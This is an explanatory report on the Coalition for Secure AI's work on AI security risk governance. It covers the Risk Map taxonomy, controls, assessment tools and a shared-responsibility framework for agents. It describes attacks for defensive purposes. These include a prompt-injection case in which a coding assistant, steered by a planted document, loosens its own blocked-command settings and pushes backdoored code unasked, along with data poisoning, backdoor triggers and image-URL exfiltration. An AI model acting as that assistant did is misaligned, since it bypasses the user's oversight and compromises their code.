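# The Coalition for Secure AI's workstream on AI security risk governance

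## What the workstream is and what it was asked to produce

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that publishes free guidance and software for protecting AI systems against attack. It launched on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum and runs under OASIS Open, a nonprofit that develops open standards and open-source software. CoSAI divides its technical work among four workstreams. Workstream 3 deals with AI security risk governance, which covers how an organization identifies the security risks its AI systems carry, decides who must act on them and checks the result. The workstream's founding task was to give organizations a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard.

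### Sponsors, board and contributors

Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, wrote that Google had spent the previous year pulling the coalition together. They named thirteen other founding members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. A year later the project had more than 45 partner organizations. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) lists eleven premier sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the accountancy firm EY, and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Snyk. Most of the eleven sell AI systems, cloud services or security products, so the firms that shape the guidance would often have to follow it themselves or could sell products that help others follow it.

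Each sponsor has one vote on CoSAI's Project Governing Board, which, according to CoSAI, approves official publications, oversees the budget and defines the workstreams. A Technical Steering Committee advises the board. It includes members from the sponsors and has appointed seats for academic, nonprofit and government bodies. CoSAI names David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the committee.

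Technical participation is free. Anyone, with or without a sponsor, can join a workstream call or propose text on GitHub, the code-sharing site where CoSAI keeps its work. But contributors must sign a licence agreement, which CoSAI says allows work to advance through OASIS's standards stages and perhaps on to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Workstream 1 covers the software supply chain, meaning where a model came from, who trained it and whether anyone tampered with it on the way. Workstream 2 advises defenders, the security staff who must decide what to buy and build as their employers and attackers adopt AI. Workstream 4 writes design patterns for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and access rights to carry out tasks by themselves. It is the newest workstream, dating from OASIS Open's June 2025 press release *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes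 Palo Alto Networks and Snyk*. Workstream 3 overlaps with all of these because a list of AI security risks has to include risks to supply chains and agents.

### The vocabulary

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) defines an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate outcome from developing, deploying or using AI, and a mitigation as an action that makes a risk less likely or less damaging. Security teams usually say "control" for much the same thing, a measure that prevents, detects or limits a security risk, such as restricting who may alter a model's training data. A taxonomy sorts risks and controls into defined categories so that different teams use the same name for the same problem.

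A checklist is a list of items to mark as done or not done. A scorecard turns those marks into a rating, so a manager can compare two systems, or the same system at two dates. A scorecard is harder to build because someone has to decide how much each item should count.

Two attacks come up often in AI security. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Srinivasan and Rao (2026) give an example of prompt injection in Kilo Code, an AI coding assistant. The attacker writes instructions into an ordinary project document. The assistant reads the document while analysing the project, edits its own configuration file to allow commands that its settings had blocked, and then commits and pushes code containing a backdoor without asking the user.

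### The mandate of July 2024

The founding document, CoSAI's *OP Charter* ("OP" stands for open project), called for the third workstream to develop "a risk and controls taxonomy, checklist, and scorecard" to guide practitioners in four activities. Readiness assessment means determining whether a product is fit to launch. Management means choosing and applying controls, monitoring means watching them once the product is in use, and reporting means telling executives, customers or auditors about the current state of the product's security.

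The charter named the workstream AI Security and Privacy Governance, and the group's tools were to cover both subjects. Adkins and Venables mentioned only security in their launch announcement. The workstream is now called AI Security Risk Governance, and CoSAI describes the taxonomy as "security-focused." CoSAI has also extended the task from AI products to services and components, and it lists further proposed deliverables: responsible scaling policies (commonly, rules that require stricter safeguards for more capable models), recommendations for executive risk committees, and a rubric for judging whether an organization is ready to launch.

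CoSAI's charter limits the scope to attacks, such as model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. It excludes what it calls content safety, including misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, and the generation of malware or phishing messages.

"Risk" therefore has a narrow meaning in Workstream 3's output. It includes an outsider planting text that causes a hospital chatbot to reveal patient records, but CoSAI leaves hallucinations, such as the chatbot making up a drug dose, to others. A company could put every suitable CoSAI control in place and still run a biased or unreliable system, so a good result on a CoSAI checklist would be evidence about security but little else.

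The project's scope is less clear on malware and privacy. Malware generation is out of scope, yet the charter makes Workstream 2 responsible for countering the offensive cyber capabilities of AI models. By July 2025, Workstream 2 was listing consumer privacy as out of scope, along with safety, fairness and explainability, but attacks that extract personal data remained in scope.

### The missing landscape paper

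The charter set no completion date for the taxonomy, checklist and scorecard, but it gave CoSAI until the end of 2024 to produce a preliminary paper surveying the landscape and its members' expertise on each of the three founding workstreams. For governance, the survey was to include best practices or a scorecard for analysing risk. The wording doesn't make clear whether the founders meant one paper or three.

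Workstreams 1 and 2 each published a landscape paper, about half a year late. Workstream 1's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* came out in June 2025, and OASIS Open called it CoSAI's first landscape paper. Workstream 2's paper followed in July 2025, and CoSAI described it as a landscape paper too.

A search found no counterpart from Workstream 3. None appears in CoSAI's *Security Guidance*, an undated list of the project's publications whose newest entry is from 20 January 2026. Nor does one appear in the April to September 2025 posts in CoSAI's *News & Blogs*, in CoSAI's posts from April to October 2026, or in the round-up of the project's second year by CoSAI (2026). Members may still have written one, and a draft could be in the workstream's GitHub repository or in unannounced working papers. Either way, the public lacks the document in which the group would have compared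 existing work before building its own taxonomy.

### What Workstream 2 found instead

The nearest published substitute is CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), which the governing board approved on 14 July 2025. An earlier draft was subtitled *Review of Frameworks and Identification of Gaps*, and the review is still the most useful part for understanding Workstream 3's task. The paper's contributors, mostly from technology and security companies, reviewed the main frameworks as they stood in mid-2025.

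| Framework | Strength, according to Workstream 2 | Gap, according to Workstream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, the US standards institute) | Thorough governance structure; good at identifying risks | Few specifics on how to reduce them; assumes software releases at intervals, while models change continuously |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model (CISA, the US cybersecurity agency) | Securing access to AI systems | Leaves out recommendations on integrating AI |
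| ATLAS (MITRE, a US research nonprofit) | Documents more than 80 techniques for attacking AI | Lacks the matching countermeasures |
| Top 10 for LLMs (OWASP, a software security nonprofit) | Advice that teams can act on at once | Covers only language models; fits poorly with company-wide risk management |
| Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix (Amazon Web Services) | Shows who is responsible under different forms of deployment | Little practical detail |
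| AI Risk Repository (MIT) | Catalogues more than 1,000 risks | Minimal guidance for defenders |

The contributors thought these gaps shared a cause, which was that the frameworks grew out of security for traditional software. Such software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model takes in both as text, which is why prompt injection works. Some weaknesses of an AI system appear only in use, so inspecting the code beforehand will miss them. Version numbers are also less useful to a tester than they used to be, because the same model can give different outputs depending on its settings and the earlier conversation.

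The contributors' sharpest complaint is that no guidance connects high-level advice for boards, such as "establish AI governance", with technical advice for engineers, such as using gradient masking to make certain attacks harder to compute. Security teams have to improvise the steps between. Workstream 3's tools would help fill that gap, since a taxonomy that ties each risk to controls, and each control to somebody's job, is one way to connect a board's goals to engineers' work.

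All this is expert judgement. For instance, the paper says that teams waste time reconciling the terms of overlapping frameworks, but it gives no figures or named cases. The claim is plausible, and outside evidence supports part of it.

### Would another taxonomy help?

That evidence comes from a December 2025 study by Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT. They chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 that propose ways of reducing AI risk, including NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill. They extracted 831 mitigations by hand because they had found that language models sometimes invented, merged or dropped items. They grouped the mitigations from four documents, then went through three rounds of testing the grouping on further documents and revising it. The final scheme has four categories and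 23 subcategories, and covers 815 of the 831 mitigations.

The team found that the documents use terms inconsistently, which matters more than the count. All 13 refer to risk management but differ on what it includes. "Red teaming", roughly attacking one's own system to find its faults, refers to different actions by different people from one document to the next. Only seven of the documents explicitly link their mitigations to the risks they are supposed to reduce, and four make no link at all. A company that adopted a measure from one of those four would have to work out which risk it was meant to reduce.

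The study is limited evidence for CoSAI's case. The team did not search systematically, and the documents mostly concern developers of the most capable models. The documents include neither ATLAS nor the OWASP list. Technical and security measures make up only 12 percent of the mitigations, so most of the confusion the team documented lies outside CoSAI's scope. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law studied a subject closer to CoSAI's when it compared security frameworks. It found that the frameworks overlap considerably and that little literature compares their technical controls.

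The MIT-led team produced a new taxonomy, which is ironic because Workstream 2 itself called for "framework convergence, not proliferation". Every new scheme gives security teams another vocabulary to translate.

CoSAI justifies having its own taxonomy partly by its narrow scope. In an undated proposal for industry-specific versions of its risk assessment, CoSAI contributors acknowledged that many AI risk taxonomies already exist, but argued that their breadth makes it harder for security teams to pick out the most serious security problems. A list confined to attacks would save those teams from sorting through other risks. CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) also presents the Risk Map, the catalogue that became the workstream's taxonomy, as a common language, and contributors have linked its entries to outside frameworks. In July 2026,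 CoSAI welcomed three possible rivals, OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, to its steering committee.

The argument from narrowness is sound, though a company that also worries about bias or hallucinations will need a second framework for those. The argument from common language depends on adoption, because if only CoSAI's members use the terms, the Risk Map just adds another vocabulary. How much that matters depends on the company using it. OASIS Open's *Inside AI Governance White Paper 2026* (2026), based on existing research and conversations with OASIS and CoSAI members, describes companies as having either substantial AI governance or none. That division is probably too simple, but a company starting from nothing has no older vocabulary to reconcile, while one that already has a programme will have to translate between its own terms and the Risk Map's.

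### The groups now doing the work

Workstream 3 now works through three special interest groups, smaller teams that each take one subject. The Risk Map group maintains the taxonomy.

A second group, on the security of AI-assisted code development, was just forming in April 2026. Srinivasan and Rao say it is needed because AI tools produce code about ten times faster than human reviewers and existing security tools can handle. The group plans a set of controls under which more sensitive code receives closer review, a reference design for building security tests into the development process, and a method in which AI reviewers quickly apply fixed rules while people handle the complex logic. The rules will draw on CodeGuard, which Cisco donated to CoSAI in February 2026. The group's first principle is that the same AI should not both write and review a piece of code. Srinivasan and Rao concede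 that most development pipelines do not enforce this, and that the guidance so far offers more principles than instructions.

The remaining group combines shared responsibility with governance, risk and compliance. Its subject comes from an undated proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, to divide accountability among customers, service providers and model providers. Workstream 2 spent about a year developing the resulting framework, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*. It published the framework in May 2026, when the work was already moving to Workstream 3.

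No group has the checklist or the scorecard in its title, and neither tool is among the seven strategic priorities that several board members set out in September 2025 in an update mainly about AI agents (CoSAI, 2025). On its GitHub front page, CoSAI still says Workstream 3's contributors are working on all three original tools.

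## The Risk Map and its list of risks and controls

Google created the first version of the Risk Map for its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), the company's guidance on protecting AI systems. It donated the SAIF data to CoSAI on 16 September 2025. In CoSAI's announcement, J.R. Rao of IBM expected the donation to speed up the workstreams, "especially on AI Security Risk Governance". So Workstream 3 started from a catalogue that Google had already built and used.

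CoSAI presents the map as a response to inconsistent terminology and a habit of looking only at the model. Security teams might call the same attack prompt injection, instruction hijacking, prompt hacking or jailbreaking. They also lacked a shared diagram of a whole AI system, so threats to data pipelines and deployment got less attention than threats to the model.

In October 2025 the maintainers replaced a single box marked "Agent/Plugins" with a detailed picture of how an agent works. The user's request and the system's standing instructions go to an input handler, which passes them to a reasoning core, the model or models that plan the next step. The core sends its requests through an orchestration layer to outside tools, stored memory or a library of reference documents. The results return to the core, which may revise its plan and repeat the process before an output handler displays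 the answer. In its component descriptions, CoSAI warns that this loop exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, because text planted in a retrieved document can change the plan on the next pass. The output handler is also a weak point, because an application that automatically loads an image in the agent's answer can send private data to an attacker's server through the image's web address.

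### How the parts fit together

The map starts from components, the parts of an AI system. The version of 3 June 2026 has 23, and the diagram sorts them into four groups:

- **Data** covers the original sources, the cleaning process, the finished training set and its storage.
- **Infrastructure** covers the systems that store a model and run it for users.
- **Model** covers the model, the code and processes that train and test it, and the orchestration layer with its tools and memory.
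- **Application** covers the product built on the model, including an agent's reasoning core.

The lower half of the diagram shows how developers make a model, and the upper half shows how they build products with it, so a team can find its own part of the work. Unlike the diagram, the underlying files place the data components inside infrastructure, so sorting by top-level category produces three groups.

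Each risk is a way that something can go wrong in these components. Each control lists the risks it reduces, the components it protects and the personas, or standard roles, that can put it in place. The personas listed on a risk are instead those who bear its consequences. End users therefore appear on most risks but few controls, while governance teams appear only on controls.

Google's version has two roles, the Model Creator, who trains models, and the Model Consumer, who builds products with them. This puts a hospital renting a chatbot model in the same category as a cloud company hosting models for thousands of customers. CoSAI now has more roles, which it calls personas. Its overview gives the number as seven, but its controls table from the same date uses eight: model providers, data providers, platform providers, those who serve models, agent providers, application developers, governance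 teams and end users. On 15 April 2026, the repository's front page still listed only the original two.

### The files and their automatic checks

CoSAI keeps the map in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. The maintainers edit the YAML files, and software uses them to generate the tables, most of the diagrams and the data for the Risk Map Explorer, so the maintainers don't have to correct each of these separately. A company can also load the files into its compliance software, give them to a language model as reference material or use them in automated security checks on new code.

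Editing entries by hand can easily break the links between them, so the maintainers check the links with programs. According to CoSAI's *Validation Tools*, if one component points to another, the second must point back, and the same rule applies between controls and risks. The programs also flag any component with no connections, any risk with no control, and any reference to a component or outside framework that doesn't exist. Another check regenerates the tables and compares them with the published copies.

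These checks don't test whether a link makes sense. CoSAI's design record *ADR-014* (2026) calls the schemas behind the format checks "good at shape, weak at semantics". The record lists an "Architect agent" as its author, with review by maintainers. In the June files, for example, the control for user data (such as prompts and logs) lists only one component, which CoSAI defines as storage for training data. The link passes because the component exists.

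When a contributor proposes a control and names the risks it addresses, CoSAI's process automatically adds the control to the entries for those risks. Under the two-way rule, agreement between the entries therefore shows only that the software copied the contributor's judgement correctly.

References in running text also cause problems. The maintainers found eight dead links in the published risks table and 17 entries across the risk and control files that referred to other entries inconsistently. They decided to treat only links in the structured fields as authoritative.

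They also warn anyone reusing the files to treat the text as untrusted. CoSAI promises a known format and a record of who changed what, but can't promise that the text is safe in another system. A company that gives the Risk Map to a language model has to guard against prompt injection from the Risk Map's text.

### The 15 risks of November 2025

On 5 November, when CoSAI (2025) documented its method for labelling the map, the list had 15 risks, all from SAIF. The descriptions below draw on Google's *Risks*, and the grouping mostly follows Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, which shows where each risk enters a system.

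| Where it mainly arises | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data Poisoning | An attacker alters training data to degrade a model or plant a hidden trigger |
| Data | Unauthorized Training Data | A developer trains a model on data it has no right to use |
| Data | Excessive Data Handling | A company collects, keeps or shares user data beyond what its policies allow |
| Code, storage and serving | Model Source Tampering | An attacker changes a model's code, its software dependencies or its weights, the numbers it learned in training |
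| Code, storage and serving | Model Exfiltration | Someone steals the model |
| Code, storage and serving | Model Deployment Tampering | An attacker alters the software that runs the model in production |
| Model | Prompt Injection | The model follows instructions that an attacker put in its input |
| Model | Model Evasion | Small changes to an input, such as stickers on a stop sign, cause a wrong answer |
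| Model | Sensitive Data Disclosure | The model reveals private data from its training, its instructions or users' chats |
| Model | Inferred Sensitive Data | The model works out a private fact that its training data did not contain |
| Model | Insecure Model Output | Unchecked output, such as a link to malware, reaches a user or another program |
| Application | Denial of ML Service | An attacker overloads the system with too many queries or unusually costly ones |
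| Application | Model Reverse Engineering | Someone copies a model by collecting its answers to thousands of queries |
| Application | Insecure Integrated Component | A flaw in a plugin or library gives an attacker a way in |
| Application | Rogue Actions | An agent does something harmful, by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it |

This grouping is slightly simplified, because Google traces both kinds of sensitive-data risk to several components, and some denial-of-service attacks exploit how the model itself works.

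The list also goes beyond the charter's scope, which is limited to attacks. Unauthorized Training Data and Excessive Data Handling can occur without an attacker, and CoSAI describes them as matters of policy and compliance. Rogue Actions includes an agent's unintentional planning mistakes. Google's examples of Insecure Model Output include a model writing a phishing email on request, which the charter excludes. A security team could reasonably want all of these on its list, even though some don't involve an attack.

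### Growth by June 2026

The controls table of 3 June 2026 has 35 controls and names 36 different risks. CoSAI had last updated the repository three days earlier. The list of risks had more than doubled in seven months, with all 15 original risks kept and 21 added. About half of the additions concern agents and the tools they use, including unregistered agents, agents stuck in endless loops of tool calls, and hijacked connections to tool servers. Others cover newer parts of ordinary AI systems. For instance, an attacker might corrupt a cache of stored answers or rig the benchmark that a developer uses to test a model.

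CoSAI's list keeps all 24 measures from Google's *Controls*, some under changed names or definitions, and adds 11. The additions are much more specific than the originals. For example, Google's control for input validation is a single line about blocking hostile queries. CoSAI's new control on agent execution requires a default limit on turns, a budget of tool calls for each agent and session, and an automatic stop when computing use or elapsed time passes a threshold.

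CoSAI has also tightened Google's control on agent permissions to deal with a "confused deputy", an agent that a caller uses to do something the caller couldn't do directly. Suppose an agent can read every personnel file in a company, and an employee who may see only her own file asks it for a colleague's salary. Under CoSAI's rule, the agent may do only what both its own permissions and the employee's allow, so it must refuse. If it passes the task to a second agent, the limits carry over and may get narrower.

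### Labels for stage, harm and access

In November 2025, CoSAI added three kinds of optional label to the 15 risks and to eight of the controls. A company can use the labels to filter the list.

The lifecycle label has eight values: planning, data preparation, training, development, evaluation, deployment, everyday running and maintenance. The harm label has ten. Five come from traditional security and related fields: confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy and compliance. CoSAI describes the other five as specific to AI: safety, fairness, accountability, reliability and transparency. The access label records the least access an attacker needs to exploit a risk or, when applied to a control, which attackers the control defends against. Its nine values range from an outsider with no account to an administrator, a cloud provider or an AI agent with tools.

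The lifecycle label is the least clear of the three. CoSAI may assign a risk to a stage because the risk enters there, because it shows there or because controls work best there, and the label doesn't indicate which reason applies. A team that filters CoSAI's list for "model training" therefore can't tell whether an entry needs prevention at that stage or only detection. Google's tour lists where each risk enters, where it shows and where controls work best separately.

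The labels are also incomplete. In the June 2026 table, 14 of the 35 controls have all three labels and 21 have none. Anyone who filters controls by label will miss most of the list, including red teaming and the limits on who can access a model's weights.

### Data poisoning from end to end

Data poisoning shows how the pieces work together. In the component files, data flows from its sources through filtering into a finished training set, then through storage and training into the model. An attacker can interfere at almost any of these steps. For example, an attacker could corrupt a public website that a developer will later collect, and Google cites researchers who showed that this costs very little. An insider could also slip poisoned question-and-answer pairs into the examples used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task.

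The damage may show up during filtering, in training and evaluation, or only when the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is the hardest to detect because the model works normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

CoSAI's labels place data poisoning in data preparation, training and maintenance, the last because every retraining is a new opportunity. The attacker needs a position in the supply chain, privileged access inside the company or the access of an outside service provider. The harms are to integrity, reliability and safety. Five controls name the risk directly:

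| Control | What it involves | Personas who can put it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Sanitization | Finding poisoned data and removing or repairing it | Model provider, data provider |
| Model and Data Integrity Management | Using signatures and similar proofs to show that nobody has altered data, models or code | Model provider, data provider, model server |
| Model and Data Access Controls | Limiting which insiders can reach data and weights | Model provider, data provider, model server |
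| Model and Data Inventory Management | Tracking every dataset, model and tool in use | Model provider, data provider |
| Secure-by-Default ML Tooling | Choosing software and hardware with safe settings from the start | Platform provider, model server, agent provider, application developer |

Which of these five controls help depends on the kind of poisoning. If the attacker corrupts a website before anyone collects it, sanitization is the main defence, because a signature would protect the corrupted copy and limits on insiders are irrelevant. Against a dishonest insider, access limits and integrity checks matter much more. The map records that a control helps with a risk but not which version of the attack it helps with.

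The last row of the table looks like a mistake. Secure tooling covers the training process, but its listed owners do not include the model provider, who usually does the training. Google assigned the same control to Model Creators. The maintainers may have meant that platform providers supply the tools, but a model provider who filters the list by role would not find the control.

CoSAI says outside service providers could carry out poisoning attacks, but none of the labelled controls in the June table is listed as a defence against them.

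Most of the controls in the table have two or more possible owners, and the map has no way to mark one of them as accountable. CoSAI took up this problem separately in its Shared Responsibility Framework.

### How well the design holds up

The maintainers drew the model once, in the centre of the diagram. They had considered separate boxes for a model in training, in storage and in production, but thought a single box better showed the model's central role and its ties to the surrounding infrastructure. They also grouped training with fine-tuning, even where different teams do them, because the risks and safeguards are generally the same.

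That is a sensible choice for teaching, and storage and serving still have their own boxes. It fits less well with the way many companies get their models. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it has two training processes to consider, one of which took place at another firm that it can't inspect. A backdoor could come from either. An agent may also use several models from different suppliers. A company in either position would need to draw its own version of the diagram, with a box for each model.

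Similarly, the maintainers left supply-chain risk out of the diagram because it can affect nearly every stage, and they plan to add a way of showing it. The catalogue does cover it, with entries for tampered source code, tools of unknown origin and model files that run malicious code when opened. CoSAI also discusses it at length in Workstream 1's paper, arguing that AI has an unusual supply-chain problem because a model's knowledge is spread across its weights instead of being stored in a specific place in memory.

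Because of the omission, a reader who starts from the diagram may still overlook the threats that reach furthest. The links have a related gap. Google expects source tampering to show up in a model's frameworks and code, but in June 2026 the only controls listed for that component were the general ones that apply to every component.

The Risk Map now partly covers vector and embedding weaknesses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a vector store is a database that uses these lists to find passages relevant to a question. An attacker who gets a false document into the store can influence a model's answers without tampering with the model itself. In November 2025, CoSAI acknowledged that the map did not include this risk. By June 2026, the map included a risk for poisoned vector stores and a dedicated control that includes signing documents, tracking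 their origin and looking for abnormal embeddings.

However, the new control lists the components for training data but not the one for retrieved content, where CoSAI itself names poisoning as the main danger. The new risk also covers only poisoning, so reconstructing private text from stored embeddings would have to fall under the general entry for Sensitive Data Disclosure.

The map's biggest limit for a manager is that it does not measure how likely or severe each risk is. The harm label gives the type of damage but not the amount. The access label is a rough clue to likelihood, since an outsider can attempt prompt injection while model theft often requires a privileged position, but it does not rank the risks. In November 2025, CoSAI mentioned "confidence scores or priority levels" only as a possible addition to its links with outside frameworks.

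CoSAI's published list of design decisions doesn't explain the omission. A good argument for it is that the same flaw may be trivial in a recipe app and grave in a hospital, and a universal score would hide that difference. CoSAI also tells readers to use the map to set priorities according to their exposure to risk, but it offers no method for estimating that exposure.

The number of controls listed for a risk is a poor measure of how serious or well defended that risk is. The June table lists ten controls for Sensitive Data Disclosure and three for Prompt Injection, excluding the general controls that apply to every risk. The difference may only mean that people have found fewer ways to address prompt injection.

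### Use outside CoSAI

A search found no independent evaluation of the Risk Map and no named organization reporting results from using it. The maintainers wrote in April 2026 that outsiders "routinely" load the files into language models, vendors' products and other frameworks, but they gave no examples. The repository had 92 stars and 35 forks (copies made for further work) on CoSAI's GitHub page in late July 2026. Those numbers show some interest among developers, but not whether anyone's systems became safer.

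The main practical guidance comes from Omar Santos, co-chair of CoSAI's board. According to CoSAI's summary, he proposes four phases that start with identifying a company's personas and their risks and go on to building the controls into everyday software development.

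## Checklists, scoring and the assignment of responsibility

Google produced the closest thing to the promised checklist. On 24 October 2024, three months after CoSAI's launch, the company published an online questionnaire for organizations that build or use AI systems. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *SAIF Risk Assessment*, described the result as a tailored checklist and tied it to CoSAI's governance workstream.

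The questions covered how an organization trains, tunes and tests its models; who can access the models and data; how it stops attacks and hostile inputs; whether it follows secure designs for generative AI; and how it runs agents. The tool then immediately produced a report. For each risk it flagged, such as Data Poisoning or Prompt Injection, the report gave the reason for including it, a technical explanation and the controls that reduce it.

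The designers kept the questionnaire short so that people could finish it in a few minutes. Nobody checked the answers, and CoSAI says the designers chose not to save them, though users could share their results. Not saving them was sensible, because a stored list of a company's admitted weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker. But it also meant that nobody could compare a company with its competitors, or with itself a year earlier, unless the company kept its own reports.

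### The Explorer and the missing score

By 3 June 2026, CoSAI had moved the questionnaire to an archive folder and replaced it with the Risk Map Explorer. The Explorer matches a user to one or more of the map's personas, then shows the risks and controls linked to those personas. An early version existed on 21 April 2026, when CoSAI's *ADR-013* (2026) recorded a new automatic check. Whenever a contributor edits the map's personas, risks or controls, the check rebuilds the Explorer's data and blocks the change if the rebuild fails.

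CoSAI cites another design record, ADR-021, for the decision to archive the questionnaire, but its overview doesn't repeat the reasons. The most likely reason is that the questionnaire still sorted everyone into Google's two original roles, which no longer fit the map.

Users of Google's tool answered questions about what their organization had done about security, while its replacement, the Explorer, starts from the organization's role. Two application developers will therefore see the same risks and controls, however careful each has been. This makes the Explorer good for browsing the map but a weaker checklist than Google's tool.

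CoSAI also says the Explorer works "without introducing scoring or maturity grades". A score would have let managers compare systems and set a minimum for product launches, which is close to the readiness assessment the charter asked for.

A score can easily mislead. A company with 34 of the Risk Map's 35 controls would score 97 percent on a simple count, even if the missing control was the one that stops an agent from showing employees each other's salaries. Weighting the controls by importance would help, but the map has no data on likelihood or severity to base the weights on.

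The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, has 15 questions, takes about ten minutes, and places the user in one of five stages from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". SANS tells users to rate themselves no higher than Stage 2 for any capability they can't support with a document, policy or metric. This is good advice, but a security chief who wants a high score to show the board can ignore it.

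Bill Stout, an editor of CoSAI's Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF), has built a set of free browser tools, *CoSAI Wizards*, that comes closer to the missing scorecard. It includes an assessment with live scoring and a list of priority gaps. A second version uses the same engine but changes the weights to match the Cloud Security Alliance's list of AI controls, so the same company could get a different score from each version. Stout has offered the tools to CoSAI and does not claim its endorsement.

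CoSAI is open to some kinds of grading. It lists an "Artifact Integrity Maturity Model" among Workstream 1's forthcoming publications, which would cover the origin and integrity of models and data. A grade is easier to defend there, because whether a company signs its model files is a narrower question than whether its AI is secure.

### Versions for particular industries

Contributors to Workstream 3 also proposed adapting the risk assessment to particular industries, starting with two. Experts from each industry would help write its version. The contributors gave the work top priority for the next release and estimated that documenting it would take a week or two. CoSAI warned, however, that working with outside organizations could cause significant delays, including to the Risk Map.

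A search found no published version of the assessment for any specific industry, and the project's review of its second year lists none as finished or forthcoming. The contributors meant to build these versions on the core assessment, which CoSAI has archived, so anyone reviving the idea would have to start from the Explorer or write new questions. That is a loss because an assessment written for hospitals could show which risks matter most there, which the general map can't.

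Organizations can also make the map's controls part of daily work by using Omar Santos's four-phase method, which CoSAI recommends to security and governance staff. In the phase that builds controls into software development, for example, a developer who finds the map's control on agent limits might add an automatic test that rejects any agent without a cap on tool calls. The method requires someone to decide which company or team is responsible for each control.

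### From three parties to five layers

The SRF is CoSAI's attempt to settle that. The proposal came from Workstream 3's repository, but Workstream 2 published the result. The governing board approved version 1.0 on 26 May 2026.

The idea of dividing responsibility for security comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures its buildings and machines and the customer secures the data and programs it puts on them. AI complicates this division because a single product may combine one firm's model, another's cloud and a third's software for running agents.

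The contributors to the original three-party proposal considered adopting Microsoft's model for its Azure cloud, but *Shared Responsibility Model for AI* objects that this model left out industry and regional rules and predated agents. They also considered working with the Cloud Security Alliance on its 2023 proposal. They foresaw disputes over ownership and asked whether their model might be too complex to use.

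CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has five layers. The table gives the accountable parties and typical evidence that CoSAI lists for each.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Industry rules, policies, staff training | The organization using the system | AI policy, risk register, training records |
| AI Information | Data, access to it, and staff use of unapproved AI tools | The organization; the model provider | Privacy assessments, records of where data came from |
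| AI Application | The product, its safety systems and its connections to other software | The application developer; the agentic provider | Safety tests, tests of human override, agent logs |
| AI Platform | The services and computers that run models | The platform provider; the model provider | Auditors' security reports, guardrail settings |
| AI Model Provider | Training data, model development and known flaws | The model provider | Model cards (summaries of a model's tests and limits), attack-test reports |

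Requirements pass down from the top. For example, a bank that must validate its credit model needs test results from the application's developer, who needs documents from the model provider.

CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others can do the work or support it. In its tables, for instance, the organization is accountable for staff training even when the application developer delivers it.

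The SRF adopts all eight personas from the Risk Map, but its detailed tables of duties have at most five columns: model provider, cloud or platform provider, agentic provider, application developer, and end user or organization. A firm that sells training data has no column. CoSAI gives it duties in the text, such as checking the data's quality and tracking where it came from, but a buyer can't use the tables to look up what the firm is accountable for.

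### Cloud services

How much a customer must do depends on what it rents. With a finished application such as ChatGPT, the customer mainly sets policies, trains staff and decides what data to put in, while the provider runs everything else. With a platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, the customer also designs the application and its safety systems and evaluates the available models. A customer that rents only computers must secure the operating system, the software that serves the model, the guardrails and the monitoring.

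The assignment of responsibility is clear in the appendix but confusing in the summary table. For a customer renting only computers, the table marks all five layers "customer-owned", which the legend defines as full accountability for the customer. It also marks all five "provider-managed" for the provider, which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating them. These entries contradict each other, so the appendix is the better guide for a company writing a contract.

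### Agents and their autonomy

CoSAI borrows its scale for agents from the standard levels of automation for cars.

| Level | The person's part | CoSAI's example | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the task; the system only informs | Search | End user or organization |
| L1 | Starts each action | Code completion | End user or organization |
| L2 | Approves the plan | Document drafting | Application developer |
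| L3 | Watches the agent work within set limits | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4 | Steps in for exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5 | Reviews the results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

At L4 and L5, the organization remains accountable for the limits it sets and for its plans to intervene. At L5, CoSAI also advises the organization to get contract terms that make the agentic provider accountable for decisions that span several domains.

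Organizations must provide more evidence for systems with more autonomy. At autonomy levels L0 and L1, ordinary logs and a record of which tools the system may use are enough. At L2 and L3, an organization must show that its approvals or limits work and test the human override every quarter. At L4 and L5, it must test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment, keep full action logs and rehearse its escalation procedures. For L5 agents, CoSAI recommends continuous monitoring and simulated attacks at least quarterly.

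The scale measures how freely an agent acts but not how much damage it could do. An agent that sends a weekly sales summary unattended might be at L4, while one that pays invoices after a quick human approval would be at L2 and need less evidence. An organization that follows the scale literally could spend more effort on agents that can do less harm.

CoSAI's example intervention plan is also optimistic. It calls for a halt within ten seconds of a safety violation, on the authority of an incident commander. A person could hardly notice a problem, understand it and decide in that time, so most organizations would have to authorize an automatic stop in advance.

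### The playbook and its evidence

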